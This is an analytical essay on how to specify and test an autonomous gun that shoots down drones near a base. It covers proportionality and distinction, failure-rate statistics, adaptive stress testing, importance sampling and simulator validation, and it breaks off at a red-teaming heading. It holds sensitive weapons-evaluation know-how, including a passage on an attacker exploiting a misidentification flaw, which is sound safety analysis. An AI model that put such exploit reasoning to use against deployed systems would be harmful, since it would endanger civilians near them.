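Researchers from Kitware, the University of Pennsylvania and elsewhere have since published a DARPA-funded benchmark, *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026). It breaks the Pentagon's five principles for AI (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) down into 135 things that a simulator can record. The researchers tested a simulated drone in 215 set-ups, where it searched for targets such as mobile radars with varying numbers of civilians at varying distances. The drone recognised vehicles and people well and usually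 completed its mission, but it often marked targets near bystanders when it should have held back, even in the easy set-ups. The researchers concluded that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be.

That verdict is clear and useful, but not surprising. The listed conditions for the drone to engage a target concern its confidence in what it has detected, and none concerns bystanders. The benchmark also tested only whether the drone left targets near civilians unmarked, which is much easier to score than whether the expected harm was excessive.

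A run's score is the difficulty of the easiest check that the system passed, and a separate "confidence" figure gives the share of checks passed. In a worked example, a system passes checks of difficulty 30, 50 and 80 and scores 30 with full confidence. If it fails only the easiest check, its score rises to 50 and its confidence falls to about 67 per cent. A manufacturer that advertised only the score could therefore make a system that failed a check look better than one that passed them all.

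Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, combine several ethical measures into one, weighting each by how much it varies between simulated scenarios. They accept that if casualties are high in every scenario, casualties should count for less, because they do little to distinguish the options. This weighting may help a program search for informative tests, but it would be a terrible rule for deciding whether to attack. They leave the final choice, and any principle that nobody can measure, to a commander.

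### The argument for human judgment

The ICRC maintains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) that the commanders and combatants who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must themselves determine whether it is lawful. It accepts that machines may do some technical tasks, but not this one. Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute took the same view in his evidence to the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). "Weapons do not comply with the law," he said, and the evaluations needed for distinction and proportionality "cannot be fully automated".

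Taken alone, this argument is about who is responsible. A commander could accept it, write a rule for the gun and answer for the results. Showing that no such rule would be good enough takes a further argument, based on how much the weighing depends on circumstances. Destroying a bridge may be worth a great deal on the morning of an offensive and almost nothing the next day. The ICRC (2026) also points out that the user of an autonomous weapon cannot know in advance exactly what it will strike, because the weapon responds to a general target profile.

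Some lawyers also distrust the numbers. Jessica Dorsey, in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, traces the habit of quantifying such decisions to the Vietnam War and argues for a fuller understanding of civilian harm. She stresses that attackers must exhaust their precautions before and during the weighing, so a favourable ratio can't excuse failing to look for a safer option. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, by scholars of law and philosophy, adds that predictable behaviour is not enough, and that tests must also give commanders confidence that a weapon will follow the law of war. That confidence is harder to have in a machine than in a person whose values they know.

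People sometimes misjudge proportionality. Lord Houghton, a former head of the British armed forces, told the Lords committee that humans are probably sometimes as prone to error as machines. People also disagree about proportionality, which is a bigger problem for testers than for commanders. A commander has to reach one reasonable decision and answer for it, but testers need an agreed answer for each of thousands of scenes.

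### Making the judgment smaller

The main reply is to choose tasks that leave the machine little to judge. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) itself recommends this for the autonomous weapons it would allow. It calls for a ban on those that target people or have unpredictable effects, and would limit the rest to targets that are military by nature and restrict how long, where and on what scale they operate (ICRC, 2022). Armed forces already do much of this. According to the ICRC's 2025 paper, they generally use autonomous weapons only against targets such as missiles, radars and warships. They mostly use them where civilians are absent or kept out by barriers, and almost always with an operator watching.

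Boulanin told the Lords committee that a weapon could loiter for ten minutes instead of three hours, and that warnings or fences could keep civilians away. The commander then judges the whole period of operation before activating the weapon. Lord Houghton argued that this is ordinary delegation. If tests show that the risk of unlawful behaviour is acceptable, and the system is not a black box, a minister or commander can authorise it and remain accountable. Charles Ovink of the UN's disarmament office replied that this was "a very big 'if'", and asked how far anyone can answer for behaviour they could not reasonably have expected.

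His question gives testers a feasible task, which is to show that a gun's effects stay within the limits the commander relied on. They don't have to show that the gun judges proportionality well. Training can help with the commander's part. Bartelt (2026), in *Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describes a program at the US military academy that scores the ethics of leaders' tactical decisions about such weapons.

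### The gun against drones

In wartime, a worst-case calculation can show that a gun allowed to attack only drones meets the proportionality test. Suppose engineers show that falling rounds and debris would kill a civilian in at most 1 of 100,000 engagements, while a hostile drone that gets through would kill someone on the base in at least 1 of 100 cases. Stopping a drone then prevents about 1,000 times as many expected deaths as it risks. The exact value of p doesn't matter, because the shot would be allowed at any reasonable value. The commander can approve the calculation once, and testers can check the figures behind it.

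The approval is valid only while its assumptions are true. If the base holds an open day and thousands of people gather under the gun's line of fire, the margin could disappear. The specification should therefore limit how many people may be in the area where debris could fall, and require the officer to check this at each activation. In rare cases that the calculation doesn't cover, such as the paraglider behind the drone, the gun can hold its fire. The base may lose a fuel store as a result, but holding fire breaks none of the three duties, because they restrict attacks and don't require them.

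Distinction is harder to write as a rule, even for objects. A photographer's drone and one carrying a grenade may be the same model. The authority can close the airspace to civilian drones and publish the closure, which makes any drone inside more likely to be hostile, but a hobby drone that strays in is still civilian property. If the authority counts shooting it down like any other wrongful engagement, that one mistake will use up the gun's allowance for 100 years. A separate, looser limit for uncrewed civilian drones would be more sensible, since shooting one down by mistake destroys property rather than killing someone.

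### The gun against intruders

Suppose the authority also lets the gun fire at people who climb the fence. A climber may be a saboteur, a drunk teenager or a soldier who has forgotten her pass. The gun would have to tell them apart by what they are doing and intend to do, and recognise when one of them gives up. "The gun shall not fire at anyone with both hands raised" is testable, but it doesn't protect a wounded man who can't raise his hands, and an attacker could exploit it to get closer.

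If 20 people a day come near the fence, the gun will encounter 730,000 in 100 years, and the same harm limit would let it wrongly shoot one of them. If officers reviewing the recordings disagreed about only 1 per cent of these people, testers would have 7,300 disputed cases and no agreed way to score them. Fixing the place and duration doesn't remove the problem, because the difficult judgment is about each person, and the commander can't make it before that person arrives.

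In August 2026 the heads of the United Nations and the Red Cross also objected on moral grounds, calling the autonomous targeting of humans by machines a "moral red line" (Al-Monitor, 2026). Some people dispute that principle, but the testing problem is reason enough to leave this permission out of the specification. The gun could instead track the intruder, sound an alarm and call a guard.

### Police and private security

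In peacetime the law of war doesn't apply, even at a military base, and the rules on force are stricter. Under the United Nations' Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms, adopted in 1990, police may intentionally kill only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life. They should normally identify themselves and give a warning first. They may not shoot a burglar for cutting a fence, although a soldier in war may shoot an enemy fighter who is walking away or asleep. Police also can't justify a bystander's death by military advantage, which the law of war sometimes allows.

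A machine would have to judge whether a threat to life is imminent and whether anything short of shooting would stop it. Both judgments depend on what a particular person is about to do, so they are at least as hard to specify as the decision about the intruder in wartime. Private guards generally have no wider right to kill than other citizens, and their employer doesn't gain one by owning the factory they protect.

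Even the gun that attacks only drones needs a new legal basis in peacetime, because its worst-case calculation relied on the law of war and assumed the drones were hostile. The specification should therefore state which body of law applies to each mode of operation and leave the choice of mode to an officer.

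## How many trials a claimed failure rate needs

Once the authority has written the rules for each mode, it has to check that the gun stays within its harm limit, which is to fire at no more than 1 in 7.3 million harmless tracks. The most direct method is to give the gun many harmless tracks and count how many it would fire at.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the gun wrongly fires at a fraction p of harmless tracks. It then handles any one track correctly with probability 1 − p, and n independent tracks in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If testers see no mistakes at all, they can rule out every value of p that would have made such a clean result very unlikely. By convention, "very unlikely" means a probability of 5 per cent or less:

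`(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which requires n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p`

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. If n trials produce no failures, they show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. The trials must be independent and resemble a random sample of what the gun will meet in use.

For the gun's limit, 3/p is 21.9 million tracks without a mistake. One site produces 73,000 harmless tracks a year, so the test would take 300 years at that site. A gun exactly at its limit would average three mistakes over that time, and about one such gun in 20 would make none by luck.

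A test can allow the gun one mistake, but it then has to be longer. If the gun makes a mistake on each track with probability p, the chance of at most one mistake in n tracks is e^(−np) × (1 + np), which falls to 5 per cent when np reaches 4.74. That takes 34.6 million tracks, or 474 years. Allowing two mistakes takes 46 million tracks. Testers have to decide how many mistakes to allow before the test starts, because extending it after every mistake gives a bad gun several chances to pass.

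The 95 per cent figure describes how rarely the test would pass a gun that exceeds the permitted error rate, but a gun that meets the limit can still fail. A gun with half the permitted error rate has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 21.9 million tracks without a mistake, and even one with a tenth of the permitted rate would fail about one time in four. A manufacturer therefore has to aim for an error rate far below the limit or agree to a longer test.

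The same formula applies to the gun's other requirements, with very different results.

| Claim, at 95 per cent confidence | Flawless trials needed | Time at one site |
|---|---|---|
| The gun stops at least 95 per cent of hostile drones | 59 drones | Days on a test range |
| No more than 3 in 1,000 abort orders fail | 1,000 orders | Days on a test range |
| The gun fires at no more than 1 in 7.3 million harmless tracks | 21.9 million tracks | 300 years |
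| The gun fires at no more than 1 in 219 million crewed aircraft | 657 million aircraft | 30,000 years |

Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case. The drone gun has requirements of both kinds. Testers need only a few days to measure how well it protects the base, but measuring how safe it is for everyone else would take them more than a lifetime.

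### Aircraft software and driving miles

In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA applied this argument to aircraft control computers in their paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example is a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. A system at that limit fails on average once every 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait more than a million years to see a failure. If they ran 10,000 copies at once, they would still wait 114 years.

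Engineers normally fix a program each time it fails, and a popular proposal was to extrapolate from the falling failure rate to rates too low to measure. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. Butler and Finelli calculated that, if this trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft standard, and the last would take about 340,000 years to cause a failure.

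They allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run much faster than real time. The gun's identification software partly fits this description. If a computer can replay a recorded track in a tenth of a second, it can replay 21.9 million in 25 days. It is harder to collect that many real tracks that weren't used to train the software. Simulated tracks are plentiful, but they are useful evidence only to the extent that the simulator resembles real conditions over the base.

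Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route, which starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence arrives. For an observer who begins with no useful belief, a system that has run without failure for a time t₀ has this chance of running for a further time t:

`t₀ / (t₀ + t)`

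After 100 years without a failure, the gun would have an even chance of going another 100 without one. Littlewood and Strigini also defended the strict standards that create this problem. Even at a limit of one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many critical systems, each with its own chance of failing.

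*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the argument to driverless cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of running day and night. Showing a modest improvement takes much longer because the two rates are harder to distinguish. If the cars were 20 per cent safer, the company would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same fleet, for an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating it. The paper concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before release.

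### What driverless cars have shown since

By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It reports 95 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than it would expect from average human drivers in the same areas, or about 3 instead of 58. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, demonstrating a 20 per cent improvement in such crashes would take nearly 600 million miles, but an improvement as large as Waymo's can be demonstrated in far fewer. Waymo still doesn't publish a separate result for deaths because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant one.

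Outside researchers also found a large improvement, using a broader measure. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared federal reports on driverless cars with state records of human crashes. The cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 per million for people, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

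Waymo's figures cover only surface streets, and its good record there did not carry over to freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026 as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three cars had driven into an active construction closure, and another had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt. Waymo had already paused its freeway service in May after similar incidents and made corrections, but its cars kept entering construction zones. This problem was hard to predict from hundreds of millions of safe miles because few or none of them included a closed freeway lane.

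Real use of self-driving fleets has established a low rate of serious crashes, but only for the conditions in which the cars drove. Most of the evidence came after the cars were already carrying passengers, as Kalra and Paddock expected. Waymo relies on a separate set of tests and arguments to decide whether to release new software.

An armed gun can't build up a record the way a robotaxi can. The robotaxi does useful work on every mile, and most of its mistakes are minor. The gun has reason to fire only when a drone attacks, and its first serious mistake could bring down an airliner. The nearest equivalent is a dry run, in which the authority connects the software to the sensors at working bases, leaves the guns disconnected and records every decision to fire. A hundred similar bases would collect 21.9 million harmless tracks in three years. Testers would have to investigate only the tracks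 the software chose to attack, which is far easier than labelling them all.

A dry run is probably the best evidence about ordinary traffic the authority could get without endangering anyone. However, the recordings would contain few real attacks and nothing of what happens after the first burst, when debris clutters the radar picture and frightened birds scatter. Those situations need live trials. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI*, draws the same lesson from driverless cars and calls for physical test ranges for AI weapons because simulation alone could miss catastrophic faults.

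### Starting from earlier evidence

Strigini returned to the driving study in a mailing-list discussion in December 2025, saying that its conclusion is right if accident-free driving is the only evidence of safety (quoted in Jones, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). An authority usually has other evidence too, such as tests of individual parts, mathematical proofs about the code and the manufacturer's record. If this evidence is good, fewer trials should be enough.

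Deciding how many fewer trials are needed is difficult. A full Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and no expert can honestly supply them all. Statisticians at City, University of London, developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this problem. The expert states only a limited belief, such as "I am 90 per cent sure that the gun's error rate is at most a tenth of the limit." The calculation then uses the least favourable set of beliefs that fits the statement.

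In this example, the least favourable set puts 90 per cent of the probability at exactly a tenth of the limit and the other 10 per cent just above the limit. A gun that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest kind of bad gun to expose. If L is the limit, n flawless tracks change the odds that the gun is acceptable as follows:

`odds after the test = odds before the test × e^(0.9 × n × L)`

The expert starts with odds of 9 to 1 and needs odds of 19 to 1 to be 95 per cent certain. That requires 6.1 million flawless tracks, which would take 83 years at one site instead of 300. A dry run at 100 bases could finish in ten months.

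The number of tracks saved depends heavily on how sure the expert is before the test. If the expert is only 50 per cent sure that the gun is acceptable, the test needs 23.9 million tracks. This is slightly more than the zero-failure bound, because a 95 per cent probability that the gun is acceptable is a stronger claim than 95 per cent confidence in the test. If the expert is already 95 per cent sure, no tracks are needed, which gives the manufacturer a strong incentive to find a confident expert.

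The figure could be based on the record of the method used to develop the gun. If the method has succeeded in all k of its previous uses, and the authority knows nothing else about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success next time at (k + 1)/(k + 2). Eight successes out of eight would justify 90 per cent. But a success means a gun with an error rate of at most a tenth of the limit, and showing that for one gun by the zero-failure bound would take 219 million tracks. The authority would also have to judge whether the new gun was similar enough to the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure that for software. Earlier evidence can reasonably shorten a test, but a claim that it removes most of the 300 years deserves suspicion.

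### Choosing the conditions

Most of the 21.9 million tracks would be routine, such as the same airliners flying the same approach in clear weather. In a designed experiment, testers choose the conditions so that a few trials cover many combinations. The Department of Defense recommends these methods to its test teams and calls them "scientific test and analysis techniques".

Suppose testers want to vary visibility, wind, the number of drones, their direction of approach and the amount of other traffic, with four settings for each. There are 1,024 possible combinations. A well-chosen set of 16 trials includes every pair of settings, such as the thickest haze with the strongest wind, exactly once. If the gun has a fault that always appears when two particular settings occur together, the fault will appear in one of those 16 trials.

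The 16 trials may miss a fault that needs three settings at once, since they include only a quarter of the possible triples. They will also miss any fault that depends on a condition the testers didn't think to vary, and may miss one that appears only occasionally in the conditions that cause it. Passing all 16 doesn't establish a low failure rate either. Even if the testers had picked the trials at random, a flawless result would have shown only that the gun failed less than about 17 per cent of the time. Designed experiments are very good for finding faults early, and they should come before any long count of tracks.

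Testers can estimate an overall failure rate from tests in chosen conditions if they know how common each condition is in real use. If gliders made up 1 in 1,000 harmless tracks and caused all the gun's errors, the gun would meet its overall limit by firing at no more than 1 in 7,300 gliders. Testers could show that by testing 21,900 glider tracks without an error. This assumes the gun never makes a mistake about anything else, and checking that assumption by counting errors would take almost as many tracks as the original test.

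### Extrapolating from near-failures

Even when the gun makes no mistakes in a test, testers learn more if they record how close it came to firing at each track. Suppose its software scores each track on how much it resembles a drone, and fires at anything above 9. In a year of 73,000 harmless tracks, 730 score above 4, 73 above 5 and 7 above 6. The number falls about tenfold with each extra point. If this continues, roughly 0.007 harmless tracks a year will score above 9, or one in about 140 years, which is within the limit.

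This method uses extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), from Anthropic, applies it to language models. For each test question, the researchers estimated the probability that the model would give a particular harmful answer. The highest probabilities rose predictably as the number of questions grew, so the researchers could forecast behaviour across up to 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested. If forecasts for the gun reached equally far, testers could learn something about tens of millions of tracks from tens of thousands.

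The forecast assumes that later inputs come from the same source as the test inputs, and that near-failures give warning of failures. Littlewood and Strigini explain why the second assumption is risky for software. A bridge bends more as the load on it grows, but a program can work on one input and fail completely on another that is almost identical. The gun's highest scores might come from large birds and tail off smoothly, but no amount of data on birds would predict a score of 12 for a home-built glider with an unusual wing. Near-failures are therefore more useful for rejecting a gun than for approving one. If several harmless tracks a year score above 8, the authority can reject the gun without waiting for it to select the wrong target.

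### Attackers, changing traffic and updates

All these calculations also assume that nobody chooses the gun's inputs to make it fail. Suppose the gun mistakes a light aircraft for a drone whenever a metallic balloon drifts beneath it, which happens by chance in 1 of 100 million harmless tracks. That is about once in 1,400 years at one site, so the flaw hardly affects the error rate, and a test of 21.9 million tracks would miss it about 80 per cent of the time. But someone who discovers the flaw can release a balloon whenever a light aircraft approaches. The rate of wrongful engagements then depends on how often the attacker tries, which testers can't estimate from recordings of past traffic. Testing more ordinary tracks is a poor way to find such flaws, so testers have to search for them as an attacker would.

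Ordinary traffic changes as well. Suppose that after the test a company begins flying air taxis near the base, and they make up 1 per cent of harmless tracks. If the gun fires at only 1 in 10,000 of them, that adds one wrongful engagement about every 14 years. The gun would then exceed its limit several times over, even if the original test was flawless. Butler and Finelli warn that a failure rate that changes over time takes even more testing to establish, since a result from one period may not hold in another. A 300-year test would be useless for this reason alone, because the aircraft and drones of its first decade would no longer be flying at the end.

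Many tracks also resemble one another too closely to count as independent trials. A flock of gulls may produce 50 tracks that the gun classifies all correctly or all incorrectly. If all 21.9 million tracks came in groups like this, testers would have only 438,000 independent trials. A flawless result would still show that the gun misclassified a group no more than once in 100 years at one site, but that one error could cause 50 wrongful engagements. An airliner arriving on the same approach every morning raises a similar problem. Testers can reduce the problem by counting flocks, flights or days instead of tracks, although this lengthens the test.

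Software updates cause the most practical difficulty. An authority can't avoid them, because attackers will change their drones and the gun's developers will have to respond. Strictly, each new version starts with no record. If the developers released one every month, a single site would record only about 6,000 harmless tracks on each. Even if none led to a mistake, the zero-failure bound would allow an error rate of up to 1 in 2,000, or 36 wrongful engagements a year.

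Waymo faces the same problem. Most of its published analysis combines miles driven on all its software versions because, it says, separating them would leave too little data for each. Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Sataua that the constant software changes make it hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles. Combining versions is reasonable for judging whether robotaxis have made the streets safer so far, but an authority deciding whether to switch on the gun needs to know about the version it is running now.

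Starting again from zero would be excessive for an update that only corrects a spelling mistake on the officer's screen. For changes to how the gun identifies or attacks targets, though, Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and that only a long run without failure seems to give confidence that it hasn't. Replaying old recordings through the new version can quickly supply part of that run. The replay is weaker evidence if the developers used the same recordings to design the fix, because the new version may improve only on those tracks. The authority should therefore keep some recordings that the developers never see, and decide before the first update which changes will require new ones.

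## Searching for failures with simulation and adversaries

Testers who only replay ordinary traffic will probably never learn that a metallic balloon makes the gun mistake a light aircraft for a drone. They could learn this in an afternoon by flying a balloon under an aircraft with the gun unloaded, but only if somebody thought of trying it. A computer can try thousands of odd combinations that nobody has thought of. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* lists three possible goals for such a search: to find any failure, to find the most likely failure, or to estimate how likely failure is overall. These goals are easy to confuse, but a search can find hundreds of failures in a night without showing how often any of them would happen at the base.

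### Live, virtual and constructive tests

The Department of Defense classifies tests by how much of them is real. A live test uses real equipment in a real place, as when the gun fires at small drones on a range. In a virtual test, real people operate simulated equipment. For example, an officer might practise stopping a simulated gun. A constructive test simulates the people as well, so a computer can run thousands of engagements overnight.

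Testers often mix these methods. For example, they could have the real gun, unloaded and still at the base, track real airliners while a computer adds simulated drones to its radar data. This would let them simulate an attack beside a full airliner without endangering anyone. The department recommends starting with mostly constructive tests and adding virtual and live parts as the system matures.

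It also advises testers to run the system's actual software in the simulator where they can, since a simplified copy would have different flaws. This can be slow because some decision software works properly only in real time. One computer could then run only 480 three-minute engagements a day.

### Boundary and outlier search

In a boundary search, testers look for the conditions at which the system's behaviour changes. For example, the gun may fire at a particular hostile drone when visibility is five kilometres but not when it is one kilometre. Testing every ten metres in between would take about 400 runs. Testers can locate the change to within ten metres in nine runs by trying the midpoint and then repeatedly halving the interval in which the decision changes.

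Halving works only if the result changes just once. If the gun also fails in a narrow band around four kilometres, perhaps because it switches from camera to radar there, the search may skip that band. When a dozen conditions vary, testers need software that chooses each new run based on where earlier results changed quickly.

Outlier search goes through finished runs for results that differ sharply from the rest. The gun might usually identify a drone within a second but once take four seconds. If it still hit the drone, a count of passes and failures would not show the delay. The department suggests using both kinds of search to decide which expensive live tests to run.

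### Adaptive stress testing

Some failures happen only when several events occur in the right order, such as a gust, a flock of birds and a turning aircraft. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length, so nobody can try them all. In adaptive stress testing, a learning program controls the disturbances in a simulator and discovers by trial and error which sequences make the system fail. It tries to maximise a score:

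`score = sum of log p(x) over all steps + (R if the system fails, −d if it does not)`

Here p(x) is the probability of the disturbance at each step, R is a bonus for causing a failure, and d measures how far the system was from failing. The penalty d guides the program towards failure before it has caused one. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among sequences that cause a failure, the most likely one scores highest.

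Likelihood matters because almost any system will fail if conditions are bad enough. *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an early experiment in which a learning program found that dense fog disabled a simulated car's perception and made it stop in the middle of driving. The same finding about the gun would be little use, since its operating envelope already excludes dense fog.

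The best-known early study, *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018), tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. A failure was defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The study's search program found a failure in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. Random simulation found none in the two-aircraft encounters with the same computing time.

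The program was steering the aircraft towards each other, so the 18 per cent is not an estimate of risk. Many of the near-collisions required very unusual flying, such as a pilot who first did the opposite of what the system advised. In the other 82 encounters, the researchers couldn't tell whether a near-collision was impossible or the search had failed to find one.

A more worrying failure involved three aircraft. ACAS X coordinated them in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages. The system then gave them all the same climb rate, so they drew closer without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

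Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and its predecessor side by side, and rewarded the program for finding encounters in which only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting positions, it found 28 flight paths on which only ACAS X had a near-collision and 39 on which only the older system did. The same method would be useful for checking updates to the gun's software, because a version that is better on average may still be worse in particular situations.

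Until recently, researchers had demonstrated these methods mainly on simple driving software. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tried two of them on a commercial driverless truck system, with support from Torc Robotics. In the simulation, a car moved into the truck's lane while the search program distorted the truck's estimate of the car's position. Random distortions caused no collisions in 2,000 runs, while adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6 per cent of 300 runs.

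Most of those collisions followed a similar pattern, a problem called mode collapse. A thousand simulated failures of the gun would likewise count as one discovery if they all involved the same glider at dusk. The other method repeatedly trains a generative model on the most dangerous runs so far, then uses it to produce new ones. It caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied and more likely to happen. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked in time. The researchers blamed the planning software for the other five.

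Engineers are also extending adaptive stress testing to ships, as in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026). The method suits systems from outside suppliers because testers need only a simulator and the finished software, not its source code.

### Importance sampling

To estimate how often failures will happen, testers can simulate dangerous situations more often than they occur in reality and then correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. If p(x) is the probability of situation x in real traffic, and q(x) is its probability in the simulation, the estimated failure rate after n runs is:

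`estimate = (1/n) × sum of fail(x) × p(x)/q(x)`

fail(x) is 1 if the gun wrongly fires and 0 if it doesn't. The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the weight. A situation that testers simulate 5,000 times as often as it really occurs gets a weight of 1/5,000. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) explains that the weights cancel the oversampling, so the estimate is correct on average.

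Suppose gliders at dusk make up 1 in 10,000 harmless tracks at the base, and testers use them for half of 100,000 simulated tracks.

| | Gliders at dusk | All other harmless tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real traffic | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| Share of simulated tracks | 50% | 50% |
| Weight | 0.0002 | about 2 |
| Simulated tracks | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Times the gun fires | 100 | 0 |

The estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 100,000, or 1 wrongful engagement in 5 million harmless tracks. The limit is 1 in 7.3 million, so the gun fails. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a difference this large. Ordinary simulation would have needed 500 million tracks to produce 100 such errors.

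A passing result would have been less conclusive. If the gun had fired at only 10 of the gliders, the estimated error rate would have been 1 in 50 million, well within the limit. But by the zero-failure bound, 50,000 other tracks without an error show only that the gun fires at fewer than about 1 in 17,000 of them, and that bound is hundreds of times the permitted rate. Importance sampling saves time only if testers already know where the errors are or can rule them out elsewhere by another method.

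The estimate also depends on how common gliders are. If they made up 1 in 20,000 tracks, the gun in the table would average 1 error in 10 million and meet the limit. Attacks have no stable probability, and *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) points out that realistic tests of autonomous systems rarely have the probabilities that ordinary importance sampling requires.

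This method suits driverless cars because researchers have a great deal of data on ordinary driving. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) applied it to cars changing lanes. In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues extended it to longer drives among many cars in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained simulated drivers that usually behave normally but occasionally make a dangerous move. They excluded from the training all moments when no crash was near, more than 99 per cent of the total.

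Each test was a 400-metre drive on a simulated two-lane highway. Estimating the crash rate to within 30 per cent took 190 million tests in normal traffic, but an average of 91,000 with the trained drivers. The tested car crashed about once in 300 drives among the trained drivers and once in 6.3 million in normal traffic. After weighting, the two estimates of the crash rate agreed within the precision of the experiment.

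The researchers then put a real car on two test tracks and fed simulated traffic to its software. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million on each in normal traffic. The experiments varied traffic and road layout but not weather, so this reduction in testing does not apply to crashes caused by fog or rain.

The method can also mislead. Under another training scheme, the simulated drivers caused more and more crashes as training went on, yet the weighted estimate came out too low. The drivers had probably concentrated on some kinds of crash and neglected others. An estimate is correct on average only if the simulation can produce every situation that could cause a failure, and even then a short run may miss the rare ones. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an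 estimator with a guarantee about how far its estimate from a limited number of runs can be from the true failure probability. The guarantee applies only to failures in the simulator.

### Validating the simulator

A simulator can produce failures that could never happen in reality, which waste engineers' time. Missing failures that do happen in reality is worse, because nobody learns of them before the gun is in use. The aircraft in Lee and colleagues' simulator had noiseless sensors and pilots who always followed the system's advice after a fixed delay. These simplifications were reasonable for studying the advice, but no search in that simulator could have found a near-collision caused by a false altitude reading.

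Engineers validate a simulator by comparing it with real tests. For the gun, they might fly drones, gliders and balloons past the real sensors 300 times, recreate each flight in the simulator, and compare what the software receives and decides in each case. The Department of Defense advises comparing the spread of the results as well as the averages, because a simulator with too little variation can match the average track and still omit the rare, strange tracks that make the gun fire. The department also recommends that the government own the simulator, to keep the evaluation separate from the developer's goals.

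A small difference between simulated and real sensors can invalidate a result. Suppose the forecast of one wrongful engagement in about 140 years, extrapolated from near-failures, had come from simulated tracks, and the simulator left out heat haze. If haze adds one point to each real track's score for resembling a drone, the true rate would be one in about 14 years, because each point makes wrongful engagements ten times as frequent. Running more simulations would reduce the statistical uncertainty in the forecast but would not correct this error.

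Software that has learned to recognise objects is especially sensitive to differences between simulation and reality, because it may rely on details that people overlook. It might recognise computer-generated drones by their unnaturally sharp edges and then miss real ones. Testers can reduce this risk by inserting simulated drones into real recordings, though the inserted drones may still look artificial to the software. They can also randomly vary haze, glare and sensor noise and require the gun to pass across the whole range. The exact settings then matter less, but someone still has to choose a realistic range.

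A simulator is also validated only for certain uses. If the 300 flights took place in clear weather, they don't show that the simulator is accurate in thick haze. If the gun never fired during them, they don't test how the simulator portrays falling debris. Warner and colleagues did not examine how their simulator differs from a real truck, so it isn't clear how many of the simulated collisions could happen on a road.

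Testers can rarely run enough live tests to check every failure that a simulator produces. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026), by researchers at MIT and the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes a method for choosing which tests to run. The method uses a few results from the target system to correct the simulator's predictions, then picks new tests that are likely to cause failures and that differ from earlier ones. On tasks that included controlling a four-legged robot and driving, it found up to twice as many failures as random selection or other adaptive methods. The gun's testers could choose their range tests this way, although finding more failures wouldn't tell them how many remain.

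### Red teams and deceived sensors

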